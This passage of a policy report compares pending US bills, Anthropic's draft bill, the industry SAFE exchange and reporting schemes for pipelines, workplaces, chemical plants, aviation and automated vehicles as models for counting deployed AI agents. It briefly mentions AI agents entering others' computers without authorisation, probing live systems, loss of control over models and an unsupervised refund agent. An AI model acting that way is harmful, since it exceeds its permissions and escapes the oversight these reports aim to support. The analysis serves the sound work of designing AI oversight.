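Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It would also renew a disclosure statement every year, covering only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its own safety framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would assess whether the safety measures were adequate and report at least every six months. All developers covered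 by the bill would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model.

None of these provisions requires a count of agents, runs or permissions. The bill uses "deploy" narrowly, to mean making a model available to third parties. It requires a public report with each new model that includes the model's intended use, which a company can write before anyone has used the model. The fictional travel company would file nothing because it did not train the model.

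Deployment data would fit naturally in the quarterly summary, but the Under Secretary might lack the power to require it there. The bill lets the Under Secretary issue regulations requiring additional information in incident reports, but for quarterly summaries it mentions only approaches, formats and procedures. A developer could argue in court that requiring the number of internal agents goes beyond format. Congress could grant the power explicitly with a short amendment, which would be far easier than passing a separate law on deployment reports.

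*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the bill, was reworking it and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their successors largely without people. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar framework. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Much of that use is internal deployment of agents, so either proposal could produce deployment data if companies had to report amounts, such as the number of experiments that agents ran without a person's approval.

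### Bills on incidents, agents and models

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers and pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The duty would start only when a developer discovers a reportable capability, breach or incident, so a year without such discoveries would produce no reports and no information about how the models are used.

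Two other proposals deal with agents directly. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a draft by Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, for a federal registry of trusted AI agents. His AI AGENT Act would also require agents to serve their users' interests, much as a financial adviser must serve a client's. According to Crowell & Moring, verified agents would gain access to major online platforms. This gives companies a commercial reason to register, which is unusual for a reporting scheme. But a registry used to verify that agents are trustworthy could work without recording how many people use each one.

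The Stop Rogue AI Act would come closer to producing a count of deployed agents. Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the bill after the break-in at Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that it would give the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for organisations that deploy agents. The standards would call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and tamper-proof logs of their actions.

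The fictional travel company would then have a list that includes its booking agent and probably a few agents its managers had forgotten. It would keep that list internally, because the duties Sabin describes concern keeping records rather than sending them to a regulator. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Even so, this may be the most useful of the pending bills for deployment reporting, because a company that already keeps such an inventory can count its agents in minutes instead of having to survey its departments first.

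Two further bills would require companies to publish information about their models. In September 2026, four senators, two from each party, introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce it. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, companies would disclose the data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse. They would update these disclosures when they release or substantially change a model.

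A House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC set similar requirements for disclosing training data, a model's purposes and the computing power behind it, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Under both bills, companies would describe the model at release, but they would not have to update that description even if the number of agents built on it grew tenfold.

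### Voluntary usage statistics under the Workforce Transparency Act

Only one of the federal bills aims to collect regular data on AI use. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner introduced with Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, is meant to show how AI affects jobs. AI companies and their business customers could send the Department of Labor figures on the tasks people use AI for, such as writing, coding and research. They could break the figures down by region and users' age, and show changes over time. The department would publish combined data in a public database and report to Congress every year.

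A deployment report could borrow several features of the bill. The department would set common task categories, so one company's "research" would mean the same as another's. A company's first filing would cover the previous two years, so analysts could see a trend from the start. The data would be at least 91 days old, which would make them less commercially sensitive but of little use in an emergency.

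However, the bill would require companies to report the distribution of interactions across tasks, which they could do without giving the total. Suppose travel bookings make up 5% of a company's interactions in both 2026 and 2027. If the total rose from one million to ten million, travel interactions would rise from 50,000 to 500,000, but the reported share would stay at 5%. The bill also counts both a question to a chatbot and a long run by an agent as interactions, and it has no category for permissions or approvals.

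Its definitions would also exclude systems that a company designs and markets mainly for its own internal use, and systems with a narrow technical function and no general-purpose capabilities. The fictional booking agent might fall under the exclusion for narrow systems, although the model behind it is general-purpose.

The bill's main weakness is that participation is voluntary. It forbids federal agencies to draw adverse conclusions about a company that declines, and it bars participants from submitting data their contracts require them to keep confidential. Companies with flattering figures would be more likely to take part, and contracts with customers whose uses are most sensitive would be more likely to prevent disclosure. A safety regulator would therefore learn least about the deployments that concern it most, though the results could still help labour economists follow broad trends.

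### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill among members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, calls it an early, private draft. The framework behind the bill would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would test their models, publish safety plans, report on new models and tell the Commerce Department about major safety incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review each company regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

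Baker Botts lists no usage figures among the required reports. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic has published more than most developers about how its customers use agents and could supply such figures more easily than its competitors.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it, a state that later required deployment reports could face a lawsuit over whether those reports count as risk disclosure. A federal law could therefore leave the country without deployment data and make it harder for states to collect any.

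### Prospects after the November elections

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committee process starts again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support a bill even if every Democrat did. President Trump could still veto it, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override him. Sabin reports that in September US officials urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI. Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

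Incident reporting has a better chance of passing than other reporting requirements. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill, Anthropic's draft and a policy framework from Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants it to be mandatory. No comparable coalition supports deployment reporting. An incident bill could help create one, because the first annual summary of incidents would lead Congress to ask how many agents were running when they happened.

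Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. A state could start by requiring reports on AI agents that serve its residents or from companies that sell to its agencies. But if several states used different forms, national totals would be hard to compile unless the states agreed on common definitions.

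### The SAFE exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a voluntary reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report incidents in which an AI system enters someone else's computers without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report some near misses.

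A member would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. The member would also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

SAFE is unusual in covering deployers and platforms as well as developers, so the fictional travel company could join. Members would keep records of agents' permissions, but only for agents involved in incidents. If 20 reported agents all had permission to make payments, a reader couldn't tell whether that permission was dangerous, because nearly all agents without incidents might have it too, and SAFE would have no data on them. The draft also offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, and members could leave.

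The table compares the instruments by who reports, how often, and whether the result includes a count of agents, runs or permissions.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who reports, to whom and when | Count of agents, runs or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted; main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers register systems in an EU database and report serious incidents to national authorities; public bodies register their uses | None |
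| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developers give the AI Office documentation on request; those with systemic-risk models report serious incidents | None; user numbers can affect which models pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months and after incidents | None |
| California SB 243 | In force; annual reports start in July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots to the Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly | None; counts referrals to crisis services |
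| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers to the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of an incident | None |
| Federal AI use inventory | In force | Federal agencies to OMB, yearly | None; counts AI uses |
| Commerce Department rule of 2024 | Proposed, never final | Developers and owners of computing clusters to the Commerce Department, quarterly | None |
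| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; under revision | Large developers to the Commerce Department, quarterly, yearly and after incidents | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced | Developers to the Commerce Department, within seven days of a discovery | None |
| AI AGENT Act | Draft | Agents join a federal registry | A list of registered agents, with no count of runs |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced | Organisations keep their own inventory, voluntarily in most cases | Agents, in each organisation's own records |
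| AI Systems Transparency Act | Introduced | AI companies publish disclosures when they release or change a model | None |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced | Developers disclose information about each model under FTC rules | None |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Introduced | AI companies and business customers to the Department of Labor, voluntarily | None; shares of interactions by task |
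| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Large developers to the Commerce Department, after major incidents | None |
| SAFE exchange | Draft, voluntary | Members to SAFE, within four business days of an incident | Permissions, only for agents involved in incidents |

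## Annual safety reports from pipelines, workplaces and chemical plants

Regulators in other fields have collected exposure data for decades, and their experience shows which designs produce usable figures. In the United States, pipeline companies report their miles of pipe every year, employers add up the hours their staff work, and factories report the toxic chemicals they release. For general aviation (most civil flying outside the airlines), regulators rely on a voluntary survey instead.

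### Pipelines

The United States has 3.3 million miles of onshore energy pipeline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2025). The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates pipeline safety. A company that distributes gas to homes and businesses must file an annual report by 15 March for the previous calendar year. The Utah Division of Public Utilities' *PHMSA Part 191 Reporting Natural Gas* (2021) lists two exemptions, one for petroleum gas systems with fewer than 100 customers and one for "master meter" operators, such as landlords who buy gas through one meter and pipe it to tenants.

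PHMSA's *Annual Report for Calendar Year 20___ Gas Distribution System* (2024) is a four-page form that PHMSA estimates takes about 20 hours to complete. Operators file one for each state and each type of gas. They enter the miles of main, the shared pipes that usually run under streets, by material, diameter and decade of installation. They also list the leaks they repaired during the year under eight causes, such as corrosion and excavation damage, and name the person who signs. If an operator has no record of when it laid a pipe, it can enter the mileage under "unknown".

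The form also contains a second measure of exposure. Before digging, an excavator requests a ticket so that utilities can mark their buried pipes, and operators report both the number of tickets and the number of times someone damaged a pipe. During a building boom, damage per mile of pipe may rise only because more people are digging, which damage per ticket would reveal. Reports on agents would probably need more than one measure too. For the fictional travel company, wrong payments are best compared with total payments rather than total runs, because in many runs the agent only answers questions.

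A gas distribution company must file a separate incident report within 30 days if a leak kills or injures someone, causes property damage above a set amount, or releases at least three million cubic feet of gas. The incident report describes the pipe that failed, while the annual report covers all the pipe in the system.

Oil pipelines show why regulators wanted both accident reports and annual reports. Until 2004, pipeline operators reported accidents but filed no annual report. In 2002, PHMSA's predecessor lowered the threshold for reporting a spill from 5 barrels to as little as 5 gallons, which brought in many more accident reports. But officials explained in *Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Operator Annual Reports* (Federal Register, 2004) that they still lacked the information to analyse accidents better. They therefore required annual reports, partly to calculate leaks per mile for each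 cause. Most of the AI bills now before Congress would likewise give regulators incident reports without the data needed to calculate incident rates.

#### What the mileage showed about cast iron

Gas companies laid many cast-iron mains in the early 1900s, and some are still in use. When PHMSA combined the two kinds of report for 2005 to 2011, it found that cast iron made up 2.7% of the mileage of mains but accounted for 11% of the incidents on them. PHMSA's *Introduction and Background*, an archived web page, puts the frequency of incidents on cast iron at more than four times that on other materials. The calculation takes two steps:

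- Cast iron: 11 ÷ 2.7 = 4.1
- All other materials: 89 ÷ 97.3 = 0.9

Dividing 4.1 by 0.9 gives about 4.5. Because 89% of incidents involved other materials, a regulator with only the incident reports might have sent its inspectors to newer pipe instead.

A later edition of the same analysis, PHMSA's *Cast and Wrought Iron Inventory*, attributes 8% of incidents from 2005 to 2025 to cast iron, which it lists as only 1% of mains. Dividing the two figures probably overstates cast iron's risk per mile, because the 8% covers 21 years of incidents, while the 1% appears to be the share in the latest year. Pipeline & Gas Journal gives 39,342 miles of cast and wrought iron in 2005, and the American Gas Association's *Natural Gas Pipeline Infrastructure* gives 14,608 miles in 2024. Many of the incidents happened on pipe that companies have since removed. A correct rate would divide each year's incidents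 by that year's mileage. The same mistake would produce a far larger error with agents, because their numbers can change more in one year than cast iron mileage did in twenty.

The data also helped regulators track how fast companies replaced old pipe. In 2011, after several major accidents, the Department of Transportation called on companies to replace their riskiest pipelines faster, and PHMSA publishes a yearly inventory by state to show their progress. Cast and wrought iron mileage fell by about 1,160 miles a year from 2005 to 2015 and by about 1,460 miles a year from 2015 to 2024. Publication may have contributed to the faster pace, but the mileage figures can't show how much, because the accidents also put pressure on companies and federal investigators had recommended a replacement programme as early as 1991.

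#### How the regulator chose its fields

When officials revised the gas distribution reports in 2003, they wanted data for the "normalization of incident information", which means dividing incidents by exposure. The Federal Register's *Request for Public Comments and OMB Approval of Existing Information Collection* (2003) contains companies' comments and the officials' replies, a useful record of arguments that a form for AI agents would also provoke.

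Some companies objected to reporting the decade they laid their pipes because old records were incomplete. The officials kept the field because several government bodies had identified the age of the network as a major gap in the data, but they accepted best estimates and entries of "unknown". This was a sensible compromise because it started a record that companies could improve after the first year.

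Operators also had to report the average length of their service lines, which connect the mains to individual customers. A safety consultant who used the data reported that few operators knew this length and that nearly one-sixth had entered zero feet. Officials kept the field because they had no other source for the national mileage of service lines. A deployment report could have the same problem if it required a developer to state how many of its customers' runs had human approval. As in the fictional run, a developer may not be able to join model calls into runs, let alone see whether a person approved one. An "unknown" box would at least keep guesses out of the totals.

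The officials were willing to drop other fields. A trade association questioned the need to report whether a company had tested a pipe with water, air or gas, and the officials agreed that no analysis required it. They also added a definition of "pinhole" after one company warned that every operator would otherwise use its own.

The first draft of the annual report for oil pipelines required companies to give figures for each state. Enbridge, a pipeline company, pointed out that oil crossing two states would be counted in both, so the total would exceed the amount that companies had actually moved. The officials dropped the requirement. Agent runs pose the same problem, because a developer, a platform and a deployer could all report the same Lisbon booking, and a careless analyst would count it three times.

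#### Publication, checks and penalties

Anyone can look up an operator's serious incidents per mile and download the underlying reports from PHMSA's *National Pipeline Performance Measures*. PHMSA warns there that changes to the reporting rules have caused large shifts in the trend for all reported incidents. For example, the damage threshold for reporting rose from $50,000 in 2003 to $145,400 in July 2024, according to the Nebraska State Fire Marshal. An accident that caused $100,000 of damage and no injuries would have counted in 2003, but would not count now unless it released enough gas. PHMSA also publishes a trend that inflation does not affect, because it includes only incidents that kill someone or put someone in hospital.

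On that measure, gas distribution became somewhat safer. *PHMSA Releases Pipeline Safety Performance Measures* (Erickson, 2015) reported that serious incidents per mile had fallen by 19% since 2005, though the rate fluctuated from year to year. Erickson represented publicly owned gas utilities in the group that designed the measures, so he had an interest in showing improvement, but outsiders can repeat the calculation from the published data.

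PHMSA's online system catches some errors before an operator can submit its annual report. Companies that run long-distance gas pipelines must break down their mileage in several ways, such as by diameter and by location, and the totals must agree. Under PHMSA's *Annual Report for Gas Transmission and Gas Gathering Pipeline Operators* (2022), totals above 60 miles may differ by no more than 0.5%. A senior executive must also certify that the parts on inspections, leaks and pipe in populated or sensitive areas are true and complete to the best of their knowledge. This certification matters most for false figures that an operator enters consistently, because comparing totals can't detect them.

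The maximum penalty is $272,926 per violation per day, up to $2,729,245 for a related series, according to PHMSA's *Civil Penalty Summary* (2025). Most penalties for paperwork violations are presumably far smaller. The amount based on the type of violation ranges from roughly $1,862 for a missing or inaccurate record to $9,310 for missing or defective equipment, and PHMSA then adjusts the total for the circumstances. It can take off up to $27,930 if an operator corrects a problem before PHMSA learns of it, while an operator that manipulates records to hide a violation faces the highest amounts for culpability. Unlike a flat fine, this gives companies a reason to admit mistakes.

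### Workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, requires most employers with more than ten employees to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. Employers in listed low-hazard industries are exempt. Employers must log a case if it leads to death, time off work, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid, or if a doctor diagnoses a significant injury or illness.

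At the end of the year, employers copy each workplace's totals onto a one-page summary, Form 300A. It gives the number of cases by severity, the days lost, the average number of employees and the total hours they worked. Employers must display it where staff can see it from 1 February to 30 April, even if the workplace had no cases. They must also send it to OSHA by 2 March for workplaces with at least 250 employees, and for those with 20 to 249 in listed industries. OSHA publishes these summaries under each workplace's name.

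A company executive must certify that the summary is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for an ordinary record-keeping violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Unlike the pipeline reports, the summary puts exposure and case totals on the same page. Employers must separately report a death within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours.

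OSHA calculates the injury rate as follows:

rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year.

Suppose two warehouses each have 100 employees and six recorded cases. Everyone at the first works full time, for a total of 200,000 hours, so its rate is 6 × 200,000 / 200,000 = 6.0. Many people at the second work part time, for a total of 120,000 hours, so its rate is 6 × 200,000 / 120,000 = 10.0. Counting cases per employee would make the two look equally safe. Similarly, the number of agents a company runs is a poor measure of exposure because one agent may complete ten runs a year and another a million.

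#### Using the rates to choose inspections

OSHA has long used injury rates to decide which workplaces to inspect, and for a time it picked at random from a list of workplaces with high rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the randomly chosen workplaces with others on the list. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The paper estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to predict where inspections would help most.

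This is the best evidence in the section that annual reports can make people safer, because random selection rules out most other explanations. But the benefit came through inspections, so a regulator that collected deployment reports from AI companies and had no inspectors to send could not expect the same result.

#### Under-recording

Employers write the injury log themselves, and a high injury rate can bring an inspection, higher insurance costs or the loss of a contract. Many injuries therefore go unrecorded. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared the official survey for Michigan, which draws on employers' logs, with workers' compensation claims and other state records. The official figures missed 61% of the cases, or as much as 68% when the total included an estimate of cases missing from every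 source. Some of this gap comes from groups the survey leaves out, such as the self-employed, rather than from employers' poor logs.

For *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process* (2009), the GAO surveyed doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. Over a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to provide insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log.

Companies leave out different shares of their injuries, which makes comparisons between them unfair. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the OSHA logs of 38 contractors on one large construction site with medical claims under a shared insurance scheme. Contractors whose staff rated the company's attitude to safety as poor left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at contractors with a good rating.

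A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a careless contractor has 10 injuries per 100 workers and records 19% of them, while a careful one has 4 and records 53%. The published rates would be 1.9 and 2.1, and the careless contractor would look slightly safer. The study covers one site, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but it is reasonable to expect companies that neglect safety to neglect their records too.

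These studies all concern injury counts. Hours worked are easier to trust because employers already record them for payroll. Similarly, counts of agent runs are probably easier to trust than counts of incidents. The fictional travel company's software logs every run automatically, but an employee has to decide whether a booking for the wrong week was an incident or the customer's own mistake.

### Chemical plants

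In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. For the inventory, factories, power plants and other industrial sites report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and their state on the toxic chemicals they release or manage as waste.

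A site must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and exceeds the threshold for one of the roughly 800 listed chemicals. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the site makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in another way, for example as a cleaning solvent. The thresholds are much lower for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, such as mercury, which has a threshold of 10 pounds.

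The report is due on 1 July for the previous calendar year. For each chemical, the site gives the pounds it released to air, water and land, the amounts it recycled, treated or sent elsewhere, and the method it used to estimate them. A senior manager signs the report. The maximum penalty in 2025 was about $71,500 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. The site must also notify emergency authorities immediately of accidental releases above a set quantity.

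The inventory records releases, which are outcomes, and has no real equivalent of miles or hours to measure activity. The closest field is the production ratio, which divides this year's output by last year's. If a paint factory's releases rise by 10% while its production ratio is 1.25, it released less per tin of paint than the year before. Because the ratio compares a factory's output only with its own earlier output, it helps track one factory over time but can't show which of two factories pollutes more per unit of output.

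#### Whether publication cut emissions

The law requires the EPA to put the data in a public database, and it released the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell nationwide by nearly half over roughly the first ten years.

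This does not establish that publication works without limits on emissions, because other policies were changing at the same time. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and from 1991 the EPA ran a voluntary programme that urged companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals. Every covered site also started reporting together, so researchers had no comparable group of factories whose emissions stayed secret.

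Part of the fall also came from changes in reporting rather than real reductions. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, found that some of the largest reported reductions came from changes in classification. For instance, when a site began to treat recycling as part of its production process, it no longer had to report the material as waste.

The reporting thresholds also made releases appear to fall more than they did. For example, a site might use 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and release 2,000 pounds, then use 9,900 pounds the next year and release about 1,890. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, it files nothing, and the database shows a drop of 2,000 pounds when releases fell by only about 110. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported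 releases in Massachusetts.

Publication probably reduced emissions, since the companies under most pressure from investors reported the largest cuts, but the reduction was probably smaller than the headline figures. Konar and Cohen relied on the companies' own reports, so their result is open to the same doubts, and only independent monitors could confirm that the air became cleaner. A law on deployment reports should not rely on publicity alone to change behaviour. It could avoid the problem Bennear found by requiring companies that fall below the threshold to keep filing for another year or two.

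### General aviation

A private pilot who has an accident must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but nobody has to report how many hours a private aircraft flies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the hours from a voluntary yearly survey of a sample of aircraft owners. The NTSB divides the number of accidents by this estimate to get an accident rate per 100,000 flight hours.

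The survey requires no paperwork from most owners and gives a reasonable picture of general aviation as a whole, but it is much less reliable for small groups. If a type of aircraft had ten accidents and the survey estimates its flying time at 500,000 hours, give or take 15%, the accident rate is 2.0 per 100,000 hours. Uncertainty in the hours alone means the rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4, so a drop from 2.3 to 1.9 the next year might not reflect a real change. If owners who fly rarely are also less likely to reply, the survey will overestimate flying hours, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

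A survey also can't give the FAA an accident rate for each owner or flying club, so the FAA can't use it to send inspectors to those with unusually many accidents for the hours they fly. The GAO concluded in *General Aviation Safety* (2012) that the FAA should find a way to collect actual flight hours without much burden on owners. The FAA could do this at the annual inspection most private aircraft already need, when the mechanic records the aircraft's total hours.

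A survey would be a good way to estimate how many small businesses use agents, but it would probably miss the one bank whose agent moves money without approval. A government could collect full reports from companies whose agents do consequential work and survey everyone else.

| | Who files, and by when | Measure of exposure | Incidents | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution pipelines | Operators, by 15 March | Miles of pipe and excavation tickets | Separate report within 30 days | Figures for each operator |
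| Workplaces | Larger workplaces and those in listed industries, by 2 March | Hours worked | Totals on the same summary; deaths within 8 hours | Figures for each workplace |
| Chemical plants | Sites above the thresholds, by 1 July | Production ratio only | Immediate notice of large accidental releases | Releases of each chemical at each site |
| General aviation | A sample of aircraft owners, voluntarily | Flight hours | Notice of each accident to the NTSB | National estimates |

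### What would carry over to agents

The pipeline and workplace systems require reports even from companies that had no incidents. A gas utility with no accidents still reports its miles of pipeline, and a warehouse with no injuries still reports the hours its employees worked. Mileage reports for automated vehicles work the same way. Without these reports, a regulator would know the exposure only of companies that had incidents. The SAFE exchange's records of permissions have this flaw.

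Both systems also use units that existed before the regulation did. A mile is a standard length, and employers counted hours long before OSHA asked for them. Companies have no common unit for agents. The fictional travel company might count a change to a hotel booking as part of the original run, while a competitor counts it as a new run and so appears to have twice the exposure and half the incident rate. A law would have to define a run at least as carefully as the pipeline officials defined a pinhole.

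The requirement for a named signatory would be easy to copy. An executive who must certify a list of the company's agents has a personal reason to ask whether any are missing. By asking, the executive at the fictional travel company could discover an agent that a former employee set up to issue refunds and that nobody now supervises.

The comparison with pipes also fails because agents can be copied or deleted in seconds. Gas companies describe their network as it stood on 31 December, which works because pipes stay in place. A main in Baltimore that broke in 2022 and caused an explosion had been in the ground since 1904. The fictional travel company might run 400 copies of its booking agent at once during the summer rush and 12 on New Year's Eve, so a count on the last day of the year would miss nearly all of the activity. Annual totals of runs and actions would be much more informative.

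A pipe also keeps the same material for its whole life, but the travel company could switch its agent to a new model in an afternoon. If it did so in June, its annual total would mix two systems that might fail in different ways. The company would have to split its runs by model, much as gas companies split their miles of pipe between cast iron and plastic.

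## Reporting on automated vehicles, medicines and medical devices

Automated vehicles, medicines and medical devices resemble AI agents more closely than pipelines or factories do. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives, and the same pill or implant can affect two patients differently. Regulators in these fields have had to decide what to count when the product, or the way people use it, keeps changing.

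### California's disengagement reports

Under rules dating from 2014, companies that tested automated vehicles on California's public roads reported each year how far the vehicles drove and how often the test driver or the system ended automated driving, which is called a disengagement. In its announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reported a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025.

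Journalists and companies divided the miles by the disengagements and used the result to rank developers. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The rate depends partly on where the cars drive. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles in central San Francisco and disengage 50 times, or once every 2,000 miles. The next year, with the same software, they repeat those results and also drive 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, where they disengage 5 times. The overall figure rises to one disengagement every 3,636 miles, an apparent improvement of more than 80%.

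A company could also improve its disengagement figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take over, which would make the tests more dangerous. A driver who brakes early for an unsteady cyclist adds a disengagement but may prevent a crash.

Even the California DMV's own descriptions of what companies had to report differ. Its 2026 announcement refers to drivers taking control because of a technical failure or other concern, while its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the later rule change describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. Two companies with identical cars could have reported very different numbers if they followed different descriptions.

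The mileage data was also incomplete. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4,498,066 miles for the year to November 2024, down from more than 9 million the year before. Part of the drop is probably due to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023. But the reports also excluded vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer a commercial service. When a company moved its cars from testing into commercial service for the public, the reports stopped including their miles.

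The reports also excluded systems below Level 3 on the car industry's scale of automation, which a driver must supervise constantly. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. Tesla owners there drive with its supervised software every day, and none of those miles appear in the reports.

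If companies can lower a measure without making their product safer, it will mislead anyone who treats it as a safety score. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the share of runs in which a person steps in. The fictional travel company could cut that share by raising its agent's spending limit from £1,000 to £2,000, since fewer payments would need an employee's approval. The agent would then look more reliable, although it would only be less supervised. A high share can also be a good sign, as with the experienced Claude Code users who interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. A regulator should still collect the figure because it shows how people supervise agents, but ranking companies by it would repeat California's mistake.

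### What California counts now

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The table lists the main replacements, with one way a company might improve each figure without driving more safely.

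| Measure | When companies report it | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System failures that make a person take over | Monthly in tests with a safety driver, quarterly in service | The company blames the driver's caution instead of a fault |
| Immobilisations, when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic | Monthly in driverless tests, quarterly in service | The company avoids difficult streets |
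| Hard braking | Monthly in tests only | The company programs cars to brake later |
| Miles in automated mode | Monthly in tests, quarterly in service | The company adds easy miles |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours of receiving the notice | Harder to influence, because police officers write the notices |

A system failure is a malfunction that stops the automated system from driving reliably. A takeover prompted by an unsteady cyclist no longer counts unless the system was also failing. Companies asked for this narrower measure to avoid reporting routine takeovers. It is a better guide to reliability, but someone at the company must decide whether each takeover followed a malfunction, and the company benefits from reporting fewer failures.

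Engineers often replay a takeover in a simulator to see whether the car would have crashed. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for test vehicles, closes one loophole by requiring companies to report the failure that led to the takeover, whatever the simulation predicts.

The rule for hard braking leaves companies less room for judgement. A company must report any braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A quick tap on the brakes does not count, because a car slowing at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.6 seconds to lose that much speed. Each report includes the distance to the object and how fast the car was approaching it, so the data might show if a company had programmed its cars to brake later.

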